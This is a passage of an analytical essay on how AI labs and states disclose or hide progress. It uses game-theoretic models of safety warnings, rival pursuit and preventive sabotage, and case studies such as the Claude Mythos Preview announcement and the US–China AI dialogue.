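For instance, suppose catching up is worth 10 if the laboratory is advanced and nothing otherwise. If c is 3 and h is 1, the rival needs to be at least 40 per cent sure that the laboratory is advanced for pursuit to be worthwhile, so u = 0.4. Without the proven danger, 30 per cent would be enough. In this model, a warning discourages pursuit by revealing danger and encourages it by revealing progress.

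### Why the rival speeds up only some of the time

A warning can provoke pursuit only if q is greater than u. In one such case, q = 0.6, u = 0.4, K_H = 3, K_L = 1, C = 10, and the benefit of warning is 2.3.

If the rival never reacted to warnings, every laboratory whose cost of warning was below 2.3 would warn, whether advanced or not. The rival would then be 60 per cent sure that any laboratory issuing a warning was advanced, and would want to speed up. If the rival always reacted, an advanced laboratory would lose 3 to gain at most 2.3, so no advanced laboratory would warn. All warnings would then come from less advanced laboratories, and the rival would have no reason to react.

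The only equilibrium with warnings lies between these extremes. Ding finds that the rival speeds up with probability

x = b / b†, where b† = K_H + (1 − q) · u · (K_H − K_L) / (q − u)

or with certainty once b reaches b†. In the example, b† = 3 + (0.4 × 0.4 × 2) / 0.2 = 4.6, so a benefit of 2.3 leads to pursuit after half of all warnings.

An advanced laboratory then expects to lose 1.5 from pursuit and warns only if its cost is below 0.8. A less advanced one expects to lose 0.5 and warns if its cost is below 1.8. If both had the same evidence and a cost of 1, only the less advanced laboratory would warn.

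The table shows what happens to 1,000 dangerous findings, 600 of them at advanced laboratories, when the benefit of warning doubles.

| | b = 2.3 | b = 4.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warnings from advanced laboratories | 48 | 96 |
| Warnings from less advanced laboratories | 72 | 144 |
| Rival's belief that the sender is advanced | 40% | 40% |
| Warnings that lead to pursuit | 50% | 100% |
| Times the rival speeds up | 60 | 240 |

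Doubling the benefit doubles both the number of warnings and the chance of pursuit after each one, so pursuit becomes four times as common. The rival's belief doesn't change. A larger benefit would lead more of the advanced laboratories to warn and make pursuit more attractive, but the rival responds by pursuing more often, which keeps some of them silent.

A regulator who pays for warnings could easily miss this, because the published evidence would still be sound and the laboratories publishing it would be, on average, no more advanced than before.

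The belief stays exactly constant only if all rivals have the same threshold. If some rivals find it easier to speed up than others do, a higher reward raises the belief slightly, though by less than it would if rivals' behaviour stayed fixed. In the basic model, the belief also starts to rise once pursuit is certain and the benefit goes above 4.6.

If every laboratory had to publish its dangerous findings, 60 per cent of the reports would come from advanced laboratories, and the rival would always speed up. A voluntary warning alarms the rival less because the rival knows that many advanced laboratories would have withheld it.

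### When a warning lowers the risk of an accident

A warning reduces the risk of an accident because defenders act on it, but any pursuit it provokes increases that risk. Ding gives an example in which defenders' precautions cut the probability of an accident by 3 percentage points, and a rival's rush adds 4 points when the danger is real. In this example, a warning lowers the risk overall if it leads to pursuit less than three-quarters of the time.

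Ding proves that if a laboratory's only reason to issue warnings is to prevent a shared accident, those warnings must lower the risk. A laboratory that warns takes on the burden of reporting and may fall behind its rival. If the warning also made an accident more likely, the laboratory would gain nothing from it and would stay silent.

Outside rewards, including publicity and legal protection, remove this guarantee because a laboratory may then issue a warning to obtain them. The guarantee also fails if a warning protects the laboratory's own customers while the rival's rush endangers other people.

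The results below add Ding's risk figures to the earlier example. They assume that the laboratory would lose 25 in an accident, so without a subsidy a warning is worth 25 × 0.03 = 0.75 to it.

| Subsidy for warning | Benefit, b | Warnings per 1,000 dangerous findings | Chance of pursuit after each | Change in expected accidents per 1,000 findings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.75 | 39 | 16% | −0.9 |
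| 0.975 | 1.725 | 90 | 37.5% | −1.35 |
| 1.55 | 2.3 | 120 | 50% | −1.2 |
| 3.85 | 4.6 | 240 | 100% | +2.4 |

A small subsidy helps because the laboratory ignores the harm an accident would do to others and so warns too rarely. The best subsidy here is 0.975. Above that, the extra pursuit does more harm than the extra warnings prevent, and a subsidy above 2.7 makes the warning system worse than having none. If the laboratory itself had enough to lose from an accident, any subsidy would increase the risk.

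Without a subsidy, this example also has an equilibrium in which no laboratory warns, because each expects its rival to treat any warning as proof of an advanced project. Ding considers this implausible, since a less advanced laboratory loses less from pursuit and is therefore more likely to warn.

### Adding a confidential channel

A laboratory might instead report the danger to defenders without its rival finding out. If laboratories could report only this way and reports never leaked, there would be no pursuit, and they would warn whenever the benefit outweighed the downside for them. Ding points out that public warnings can still be safer if a confidential report reaches too few defenders.

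When laboratories can warn either publicly or confidentially, less advanced ones warn publicly and advanced ones split between the two channels. Suppose that, in the example with a benefit of 2.3, a confidential report is worth only 2 to the laboratory because it reaches fewer defenders. An advanced laboratory that reports confidentially gives up 0.3 but avoids the risk of losing 3 if the rival pursues it. In equilibrium, the chance of pursuit is 10 per cent, which makes the laboratory indifferent between the channels. If pursuit were more common, every advanced laboratory would report confidentially and the rival would have nobody worth pursuing.

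Pursuit after a public warning thus falls from 50 per cent to 10. Out of 1,000 dangerous findings, laboratories now report 208 instead of 120, about 61 of them confidentially. The rival's belief after a public warning remains 40 per cent. If a confidential report cuts the accident risk by 1.8 points instead of 3, the two channels together prevent about four times as many accidents as public warnings alone. In Ding's own numerical example, the improvement is more than sixfold.

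A confidential channel also makes subsidies safer. If public and confidential reports earn the same subsidy, raising it doesn't change how much an advanced laboratory gives up by reporting confidentially, so the increase no longer provokes more pursuit. All of this assumes that the rival never sees the confidential reports, which is hard to ensure when an institution has to share them with defenders.

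### If the rival can sabotage

The rival in Ding's model can speed up but can't attack. The rest of this argument extends the example to sabotage and is not Ding's.

Proof of danger gives a rival less reason to speed up, because it would be rushing into the same hazard. But such proof can make sabotage more attractive, because stopping the project may prevent the harm. This is the motive for preventive sabotage, which is an attack on a project before it reaches a capability the saboteur fears.

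Suppose that a rival loses 7 by attacking a laboratory, including the risk of retaliation, and gains 10 in the competition if the attack sets back an advanced laboratory, but nothing if it sets back any other. A rival with only this competitive motive would attack if it were at least 70 per cent sure that the laboratory was advanced. If it also believed that the attack would avert harm worth 3 to it, it would need to be only 40 per cent sure. The same proof of danger raised the threshold for pursuit from 30 to 40 per cent.

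If the rival values the averted harm at 7 or more, it will attack after a warning however advanced the laboratory is. In Ding's equilibrium, the rival holds back because advanced laboratories stay silent so often that a warning is weaker evidence of progress. That restraint disappears here because every warning still proves the danger. A laboratory that expects an attack after any warning will stay silent unless the benefit of warning exceeds the damage from the attack, so defenders will hear about fewer hazards.

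Silence may not protect the laboratory either. Suppose one laboratory in five has a dangerous finding, as in Ding's example. With a benefit of 2.3 and no threat of sabotage, so few laboratories warn that an observer who hears nothing should lower its estimate of the chance of such a finding only from 20 per cent to 18. A state that was willing to attack at 20 per cent would probably still be willing at 18.

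How strongly a safety warning motivates sabotage depends largely on the kind of danger it reveals. Defenders can repair a flaw in a web browser once they know about it, which leaves a saboteur little harm to prevent. Evidence that the laboratory's next system may escape its control gives a much stronger reason to attack, because the danger comes from the project continuing. Even then, sabotage could cause the accident it was supposed to prevent, and a rival that takes the danger seriously should weigh that risk.

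### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old. Anthropic didn't plan to make the model generally available (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). It gave access to partners such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations, so they could find and repair flaws before attackers had similar tools.

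Anthropic withheld the details of unrepaired flaws. For many of them it published cryptographic hashes, short codes that let it prove later that it already had the details. This part of the announcement resembles a warning in Ding's model. But Anthropic also published benchmark results and said the model had the highest scores yet on a variety of coding tasks. Competitors could read about its progress without having to infer it from the danger, so we can't tell from this episode whether a warning alone would have had the same effect.

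Two weeks later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed Mythos on *The Great Reset At OpenAI*, an episode of the podcast Core Memory. According to Ding, Altman called Anthropic's presentation "fear-based marketing". The remark suggests that he saw the warning as an advertisement for Anthropic's technology. It doesn't show that OpenAI changed its plans, and Altman had an interest in playing down a rival's announcement.

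In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) argued that warnings of extinction can also advertise how powerful AI is. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) replied that researchers without ties to the big companies are just as worried, and that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. This is good evidence that the leaders are sincere, though sincere warnings can still attract customers. Ding's guarantee about accident risk depends on whether a laboratory would have warned without the publicity, which is hard for anyone outside Anthropic to tell.

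Independent tests support the claim of danger. The British government's AI Security Institute reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that the model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had done. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result doesn't show that the model could break into a well-protected one. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* put the model about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting known flaws (range 3 to 13 months). Epoch AI was less sure how much the model had improved at finding new flaws.

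Like the original warning, such tests help defenders judge the threat but also inform competitors, who get a better estimate of the lead from them than from Anthropic's own announcement.

It is unclear whether the warning caused pursuit. As Ding notes, identifying pursuit requires comparing what a competitor did with what it had already planned to do, and the public record doesn't allow that comparison. A week after the warning, OpenAI widened access to its cybersecurity programme and introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of an existing model with fewer restrictions for verified defenders. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in a post that shares the title of OpenAI's announcement, described the model as apparently "OpenAI's answer to Claude Mythos". The timing fits that reading, but OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) dates the start of the programme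 to February and presents the expansion as preparation for more capable models due in the following months. Giving defenders easier access to a model is also different from rushing capability research.

The reaction in China fits the idea of pursuit better, but for a reason that Ding's model leaves out. According to *Mutually assured disruption?* (Shen, 2026), Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese cybersecurity company 360, called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" that China must not leave in American hands alone, and he wanted China's cybersecurity industry to have a comparable model. In Ding's model, proof of danger always makes catching up less attractive, because both sides would suffer in an accident. But a weapon is dangerous mainly to its targets, so proof that it works is a reason to want one. If the proof lowered the rival's cost of speeding up by 1 in the worked example instead of raising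 it by 1, the threshold u would fall from 40 per cent to 20 per cent. However, Zhou sells security products, and his call for action doesn't show that anyone invested more.

In August, The Standard's *China fears US uses AI models as weapons ahead of Xi's visit* cited a Bloomberg report that Chinese officials saw models like Mythos as possible offensive weapons and were also considering countermeasures. A Ukrainian account of the same report, InternetUA's *Китай дедалі більше хвилюється щодо ШІ-моделі Mythos перед самітом Трампа і Сі* (2026), adds that Beijing was not preparing immediate action against American developers. It might sanction them or put them on a restricted list, but only if the United States first acted against Chinese companies. These responses are not sabotage, but they show that officials in a rival state can treat an American company's warning as news of a threat to themselves.

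One prominent warning is also not enough to tell whether advanced laboratories stay silent more often. That would require a record of the dangerous findings laboratories chose not to publish. Ding suggests comparing public warnings with confidential evaluation logs that laboratories would have to give to an overseer.

### The Navier–Stokes rumours

The Navier–Stokes effort that Ding cites is a clearer case of a company reacting to a competitor's progress, though no safety warning was involved. OpenAI writes in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that on 1 September 2026 it heard rumours that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved. These are famous open questions, each with a $1 million prize. OpenAI then set a new internal model to work on all the Millennium problems still open. Altman explained on X, "We were curious if ours could do it too," as quoted in Axios'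 *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

The company concentrated on Navier–Stokes only after its agents had solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. About 10,000 agents then worked on Navier–Stokes at once and found a solution 88 hours after the effort began. Axios put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

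The rumours concerned Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic. Buckmaster gives a different account of how OpenAI used them, saying in Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* that by 15 August the pair had solved a version of the Euler problem with an added outside force, and that they later heard OpenAI had learned of their progress and adopted the same method. Buckmaster also told Scientific American that OpenAI apparently already had a team on the problem, and that the rumours led it to focus on outside forces. OpenAI denies seeing any of the pair's work before they published it, and says the proofs differ significantly. It can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely.

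If OpenAI's account is right, the rumours prompted a new effort, which is pursuit. If Buckmaster is right, they redirected an existing effort toward a method that was already working, which is closer to copying. The rumours affected what OpenAI did in both accounts, but it is harder to say how much, because OpenAI also credits a sudden improvement in its own model, whose training had begun only days earlier. OpenAI might therefore have tried the same problems that month anyway.

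The effort also did not fit the risky acceleration in Ding's model well. OpenAI assigned computing power to a mathematical problem, and nothing in its account suggests that it brought forward a training run or relaxed its precautions because of the rumours.

The rumours led OpenAI to believe that Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved Navier–Stokes. It finished its own proof before learning that they had instead solved the forced Euler problem. Buckmaster and Alpöge had not yet published anything, but their silence didn't stop OpenAI from reacting, and it made OpenAI overestimate how far ahead they were.

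## Why a leading AI project might hide its lead from rival states

A government that learns its country is behind can speed up its own work or copy the leader, as a company could, but it can also order sabotage that few companies would risk. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) predicts that governments would sabotage any state's attempt to dominate the others through superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If this prediction is right, a project that reveals a large enough lead risks being sabotaged.

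### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The argument begins with two ways a rival's AI project could threaten a state's survival. The rival might lose control of its AI, which would endanger everybody. Or it might keep control and gain a "strategic monopoly", enough power to impose its will even on states with nuclear weapons. A state that is behind can't accept either outcome, so it has a motive to stop the project even if it doesn't know which to expect.

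Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which either superpower would have answered a nuclear attack with a devastating one of its own. The comparison is loose, because nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, whereas a state that feared a rival's AI would sabotage it preventively. Its options range from covert interference to open attacks on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think disrupting a large project is much easier than defending one, so they expect a state to lose its project if even one rival considers the risk unacceptable.

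A leader in this position is less secure than one in the contest models. In Gürtler and Münster's game, a three-step lead is safe because rivals can't erase it. An AI project of the kind Hendrycks and colleagues describe stays vulnerable until it is nearly complete, so a longer lead makes it a more urgent target. A state that fears for its survival also has enough at stake to sabotage the leader alone, even though, as Konrad points out, rivals would rather leave sabotage to each other.

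It is less clear what would provoke an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues' main example is an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. But they also write that superpowers "will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities", which suggests that a large lead might be enough by itself.

*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that states let rivals see enough of their AI work, rather than hide it, to tell a bid for dominance from an ordinary AI service. Otherwise a frightened government might attack data centres that merely run chatbots. The paper cites the Open Skies Treaty as a precedent, whose members let unarmed aircraft fly over their territory to show that they weren't hiding missile deployments.

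Advice to disclose progress suits a project that can show it is harmless. A leader can usually prove its AI's capabilities more easily than its own intentions. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia.

### A rival's decision to strike

A simple calculation, which is not theirs, shows when hiding a lead protects a project. Suppose a rival state loses 100 if a threatening lead goes unchecked, and pays 30 to strike, including the risk of retaliation. If strikes always work, the rival attacks when

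p · 100 > 30

where p is its posterior belief that the project has a threatening lead. It therefore strikes whenever that belief is above 30 per cent.

The table applies this rule to 100 projects. In the rows marked "imperfect reports", the rival's spies flag 80 per cent of the threatening projects and mistakenly flag 20 per cent of the others.

| Projects with a threatening lead | What the rival sees | Strikes on threatening projects | Strikes on other projects | Threatening leads left unchecked | Rival's average loss per project |
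| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | Every lead | 20 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 20 | Nothing | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 20 | Imperfect reports | 16 | 16 | 4 | 13.6 |
| 40 | Every lead | 40 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| 40 | Nothing | 40 | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| 40 | Imperfect reports | 32 | 12 | 8 | 21.2 |

Suppose 20 of 100 projects have a threatening lead and all leads are hidden. A rival state then sees a 20 per cent chance that any given project is a threat, which is too low for it to attack, so concealment protects all 20 leaders. If 40 projects have such a lead, the chance rises to 40 per cent and the rival attacks all 100. Concealment then doesn't protect the leaders, and it exposes the other 60 projects to attacks they would have avoided if the rival could tell which projects were ahead.

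Whether secrecy helps therefore depends on how suspicious the rival already was, which a project may find hard to judge. Unraveling could still expose the leaders if the 60 harmless projects could prove they are behind.

Imperfect spy reports can cause or prevent mistaken attacks, depending on how suspicious the rival already is. Suppose a rival sees a 20 per cent chance that a project is a threat, and an alarm from its spies raises that to 50 per cent, which is enough for it to strike. In 100 such cases, spying leads to 16 attacks on harmless projects that the rival would otherwise have left alone. A rival that starts at 40 per cent would attack even without reports, so the same spying cuts its mistaken attacks from 60 to 12 per 100 cases. The rival gains from spying either way, so a project that hides should expect more spying.

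### The dispute over observability

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that intelligence services are likely to raise false alarms and to miss real advances. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud computing service and wrongly conclude that China was pulling ahead. Or American spies might miss a new model architecture that was about to give China superintelligence.

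Chips and data centres are fairly easy to watch, but progress also comes from better algorithms. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American policymakers with R1, a model that cost much less to develop than leading American ones. Arnold adds that a breakthrough might come too quickly for a rival to confirm it, and that intelligence services would have to watch many laboratories, some with several sites. Watching can also cause trouble, because a state that catches a spy can't easily tell whether the spy came to check on its progress or to steal its work.

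Arnold also expects leading states to lie about their progress, because a state that fears sabotage has good reason to understate it. Such lies would make the standoff less stable, especially if the rival found out, since it would then discount even honest evidence that a project was harmless.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs could push states into early or mistaken attacks, but they argue that this danger comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist even without their proposals. The proposals are meant to reduce it by having states make clear which actions would bring which responses and gradually let each other verify what their projects are doing. They also argue that rivals would have time to react, since most projections have a recursion taking months or years to produce superintelligence.

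They also argue that ambiguity can be useful. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, but they haven't said how destructive it would have to be. No rival has tested that threshold by taking down the power grid.

The first part of this reply is sound, since states would make mistakes in any secretive race of this kind. But Arnold doubts that they could see well enough to avoid those mistakes, and the reply's main answer is future verification methods. David Abecassis similarly argues in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) that plans to stop dangerous AI by force assume somebody can detect progress while intervention still works.

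The power grid example also involves a different kind of ambiguity, about what would make a state attack. That ambiguity gives a rival a reason to be careful, but when a state is vague about its own progress, the rival has to guess and may attack a harmless project.

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) collects separate papers with differing views on how much this uncertainty matters. Sarah Kreps considers the uncertainty the main danger and suggests that a faster and more transparent race could be safer than a long period in which nobody knows who has what. Miles Brundage thinks speed is dangerous in itself because it leads companies and governments to cut corners on safety and security.

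### Secret bids for power

The strike calculation treats the share of threatening projects as given, whereas Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, study shifts in military power that result from states' decisions to invest. If rivals can see these investments perfectly, the threat of preventive war deters states from making them, and peace prevails. If investments can go undetected, a state may be tempted to complete the shift before its rivals can respond. Rivals know this and may strike without conclusive evidence of an investment.

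Extending the strike example shows why. Suppose a state must spend 10 on a secret bid for dominance, which is worth 50 if nobody strikes. If the rival can detect such bids, it will strike every one. The state would only lose its 10, so it doesn't try and no strike occurs.

If the rival can't see bids, neither side can settle on a fixed plan. If the rival never struck, the state would bid every time. If the rival always struck, the state would stop bidding, and the rival would lose 30 on each strike for no benefit. In equilibrium, the state bids 30 per cent of the time, which leaves the rival indifferent between striking and waiting. The rival strikes 80 per cent of the time, which leaves the state indifferent about bidding. Seven out of ten strikes therefore hit a state that wasn't bidding. Both sides would be better off if the state couldn't hide its bids.

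Lowering the cost of sabotage doesn't solve this. If a strike cost 15 instead of 30, the state would bid only 15 per cent of the time, but the rival would still strike 80 per cent of the time, and 85 per cent of its strikes would be mistakes.

This weakens the case in which secrecy protected the leader. If a rival that is 20 per cent suspicious always holds back, every hidden project can safely bid for power, so more of them will, and the rival should become more suspicious. Secrecy protects leaders for longer when leads arise without anyone planning such a bid, as when a company's commercial research goes unexpectedly well.

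Visibility may also fail to deter a bid. Iskander Rehman and colleagues, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, object that a state that halts its project ends up about as badly off as one that loses it to sabotage. In the example, that would be true if a bid cost nothing and a strike damaged only the project. The state might then bid even in full view. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a determined state would still have to spend heavily on protecting its project, leaving less for research, and that the threat of sabotage could steer it toward less alarming methods.

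*Hedging for Better Bets* models a declining state that doesn't know whether a rising one is hostile. If the declining state adopts limited containment, the rising state has less incentive to fake cooperation. Its cooperation is then better evidence of good intentions, strong enough to avert a preventive war even when the shift in power is large. This suggests that an AI leader could gain more from accepting some restrictions from rivals than from secrecy, provided its intentions really are compatible with theirs.

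### Deliberate ambiguity

States have sometimes chosen to leave others uncertain about their weapons. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) discusses Saddam Hussein, who no longer had weapons of mass destruction in the late 1990s but refused to remove all doubt because he thought the truth would embolden his enemies. Israel's refusal to say whether it has nuclear weapons may deter attackers without inviting sanctions or an arms race.

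In the model, a small power can invest in advanced weapons and can refuse inspections. A big power then decides whether to attack. Some big powers always attack, some never do, and opportunists attack only if the small power is probably unarmed.

Suppose an opportunistic state gains 10 from attacking an unarmed country and loses 20 from attacking an armed one. It will hold back if there is at least a one-in-three chance that the country is armed. If a third of the countries that refuse inspections have weapons, and the opportunist can't tell which, the unarmed two-thirds are protected too. Baliga and Sjöström call this "deterrence by doubt". Compulsory inspections would expose the unarmed countries to attack and so give them a stronger reason to acquire weapons.

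Countries may stay silent in the model even though inspectors never make mistakes. An armed country could prove that it has weapons, but not that it would keep them from terrorists. The big power might take the announcement as a sign that the country would share them, and attack for that reason. An AI leader that invited inspectors in would face the same problem, because they might confirm its lead without being able to show that it meant no harm.

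In the model, ambiguity also leads some opportunists to attack countries that turn out to be armed. A big power can reduce such mistakes by sending a tough message that amounts to a demand for inspections, but the small power then becomes more likely to arm because it can no longer rely on doubt about whether it is armed.

The model should be applied to AI with care, because in it weakness invites attack. Weapons protect a country once it has them, but an unfinished AI project may frighten rivals without yet protecting its owner, so the leader in a race wants to look less advanced than it is. A state far behind might still hint at a secret programme instead of paying for one, but the bluff could provoke the attack it was meant to prevent, as Iraq's ambiguity about its weapons arguably did in 2003.

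### Would a lead be worth attacking?

The prediction of sabotage depends on rivals believing that a lead in AI could be decisive. James Fearon, writing in the same collection as Kreps, doubts that it would be. He argues that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most important tasks at least as well as people) would not let a state reliably destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces or build a perfect defence against them. Both operations would be enormously complex, nobody could test them realistically, and the rival could respond with measures such as decoys. A state that lost the race would still have its nuclear deterrent, and invading it would still be too dangerous.

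Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also question whether the winner could completely dominate the losers. If these sceptics are right, the loss of 100 assumed in the strike example is too high. With a loss of 50, the rival would have to be 60 per cent sure of a threatening lead before striking, and with a loss below 30 it would not strike even if it were certain.

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney raise a similar doubt, noting that the United States and China are probably only months apart in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that a recursion could turn a short lead into a very long one. That is possible, but the danger of a given lead would then depend on how fast AI can improve itself, which outsiders would find even harder to judge than the size of the lead.

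The leader's safety depends on what rival governments believe. Karl Mueller points out in the RAND and Perry World House collection that a state might attack because its leaders wrongly think AI is about to make their rival invincible. Fearon's argument can protect a leading project only if officials in the rival state accept it.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives several reasons why even officials who fear a rival's lead may decide not to strike. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. A cyberattack might not stop the programme, and bombing data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. In the paper's example, if a strike had only an even chance of working, the rival would need to be 60 per cent sure before attacking.

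Rendall and colleagues don't rule out an attack, noting that the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis. They think a strike would be especially likely if the other side's leading AI systems were clearly undergoing runaway self-improvement. This gives a project reason to hide the start of such self-improvement more carefully than an ordinary lead.

China might also prefer to let the United States get there first. Mueller describes a "fast follower" strategy, in which China would copy American advances and put them to better use. An attack would destroy research that China hoped to copy. If the rival in the strike example lost 40 in research it could have copied, its total loss from striking would be 70, and it would strike only if it were more than 70 per cent sure. A leader facing such a rival should worry more about theft than sabotage.

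A further objection concerns the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, points out that a nuclear attack is an unmistakable event to respond to, while a research project has no equivalent moment when everyone knows it has gone too far. This makes it hard for a project to know how much of its progress it could safely reveal.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin et al., 2024) summarises 43 games in which players represented governments and AI companies. Races often split the players into national blocs, and the losing side used military action to stop the winner from deploying its AI. The games show that people in that position readily think of using force, but they are weak evidence of how often real governments would do so, because players don't suffer retaliation and the game is partly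 meant to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI. The findings also come from the recollections of the people who ran the games, not from a controlled comparison of visible and hidden leads.

### Hiding a large project

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state could not hide a large AI project. They criticise a proposal for an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence partly because satellites would easily spot the site, whose hardware would cost billions of dollars and give off a great deal of heat. Building the data centres deep underground would take three to five times as long and could bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Even then, insiders and hackers could reveal the project, and rivals would have years to notice the construction.

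Rivals would also draw conclusions from the attempt at secrecy. Hendrycks and Khoja say that a state would confirm its hostile intentions if it protected its project heavily while rejecting demands for transparency. That goes too far, since a state with a harmless but valuable project also has reason to protect it from thieves, but a nervous rival might well infer hostile intentions anyway.

These arguments mostly concern buildings and equipment. A project's progress is easier to hide. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that even tests of its capabilities are imprecise. A satellite can detect a huge data centre but not whether the chips inside are serving customers or training the next model. A state could therefore hide a breakthrough in algorithms inside a facility that everyone knows about.

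Hiding results while building visible data centres may be worse for a leader than complete secrecy or complete openness. If the sight of a huge new data centre raises a rival's suspicion from 20 to 40 per cent, hiding the results no longer protects the project and leaves it unable to show that it isn't a threat.

How long the results would stay secret depends on security. Hendrycks and Khoja call security at most laboratories "remarkably lax", and theft of AI models or algorithms was among the most common events in the games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe. Arnold thinks China is better placed to keep secrets, because its laboratories are harder to infiltrate and its government can watch its own citizens more freely. But leading Chinese firms increasingly release their models openly, which shows rivals much of what they can do. American companies also publish a good deal about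 their models, so a government that wanted to hide its country's lead would have to stop companies from advertising it.

### What governments said in 2026

The American government has not pretended to be behind. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump insisting that the United States is "leading China, and all others, and will continue to do so". This is weak evidence of a lead, because a president would probably say it even if it were false. But it does suggest that the administration sees more to gain from looking strong than to fear from sabotage. Rendall and colleagues also judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, which would make an early attack by the United States hard to justify.

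The U.S. and Chinese governments have begun to discuss the risks. They held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, even as Trump publicly rejected guardrails, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). During Xi Jinping's state visit later that week, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI. The next meeting was due by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

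The American and Chinese governments also agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both governments' announcements, likens the channel to a nuclear hotline. The American announcement uses the term "SI incidents" and the Chinese one uses "AI incidents", but neither quoted sentence defines its term.

The channel could prevent some mistaken attacks. If an American AI system broke into Chinese networks by accident, for example, Washington could explain what had happened before Beijing treated it as a deliberate attack. A government whose project failed for no obvious reason could ask whether the other side was responsible, though it might not believe the answer.

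The channel would do less to settle fears about who is ahead, because it gives neither side a way to check the other's denials.

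## How visibility helps rivals slow down together

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Google DeepMind chief executive Demis Hassabis said he thought he would advocate a pause in AI development if he knew every competitor would pause too. Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei felt the same but considered it "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote both men in *Racing to Ruin* and ask what it would take for two such firms to stop. The answer depends largely on how soon each firm can see that the other has stopped, so a leader that hides everything also makes it harder to slow down safely.

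To slow down together, however, rivals mainly need to see each other's conduct, meaning what a project is doing, such as whether it has stopped a training run. A saboteur choosing a target needs to know position, meaning how advanced each project is. Economists and political scientists have modelled transparency about both in AI races, but none of the models below lets a player sabotage a rival.

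### Knowing how capable rivals are

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman argued in 2016 that a race can become more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, restate their model and examine how much the result depends on its assumptions.

Each team has a fixed capability, x, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows the team down, so its performance is x − s. The team with the highest performance always wins, and its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the loser, where e measures the enmity between them. A disaster leaves everyone with 0.

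If two teams know both capabilities, the leader's safety level is the gap between them divided by e, capped at 1. If the teams are tied, neither invests in safety. If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses a safety level of x/(1 + e), also capped at 1, so the weakest teams take the biggest risks. The table gives the resulting probability of disaster when e is 0.5 and each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum.

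| Maximum capability | Each team knows only its own capability | Both teams know both capabilities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 56% | 42% |
| 4 | 5% | 12% |

When the maximum is 1, even the winner is usually weak enough to cut corners on safety if it can't see its rival. If it could see that it had a comfortable lead, it could be more careful. When the maximum is 4, a weak team seldom wins, so openness can remove little risk. But openness may also show two strong teams that they are close together, and they then cut corners. In both examples, teams that didn't even know their own capability would choose full safety, because they couldn't tell whether cutting corners would help.

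In practice, a tiny lead in performance doesn't guarantee victory. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, the published version of this research, let luck affect the result:

chance that state 1 wins = exp(m · k₁) / [exp(m · k₁) + exp(m · k₂)]

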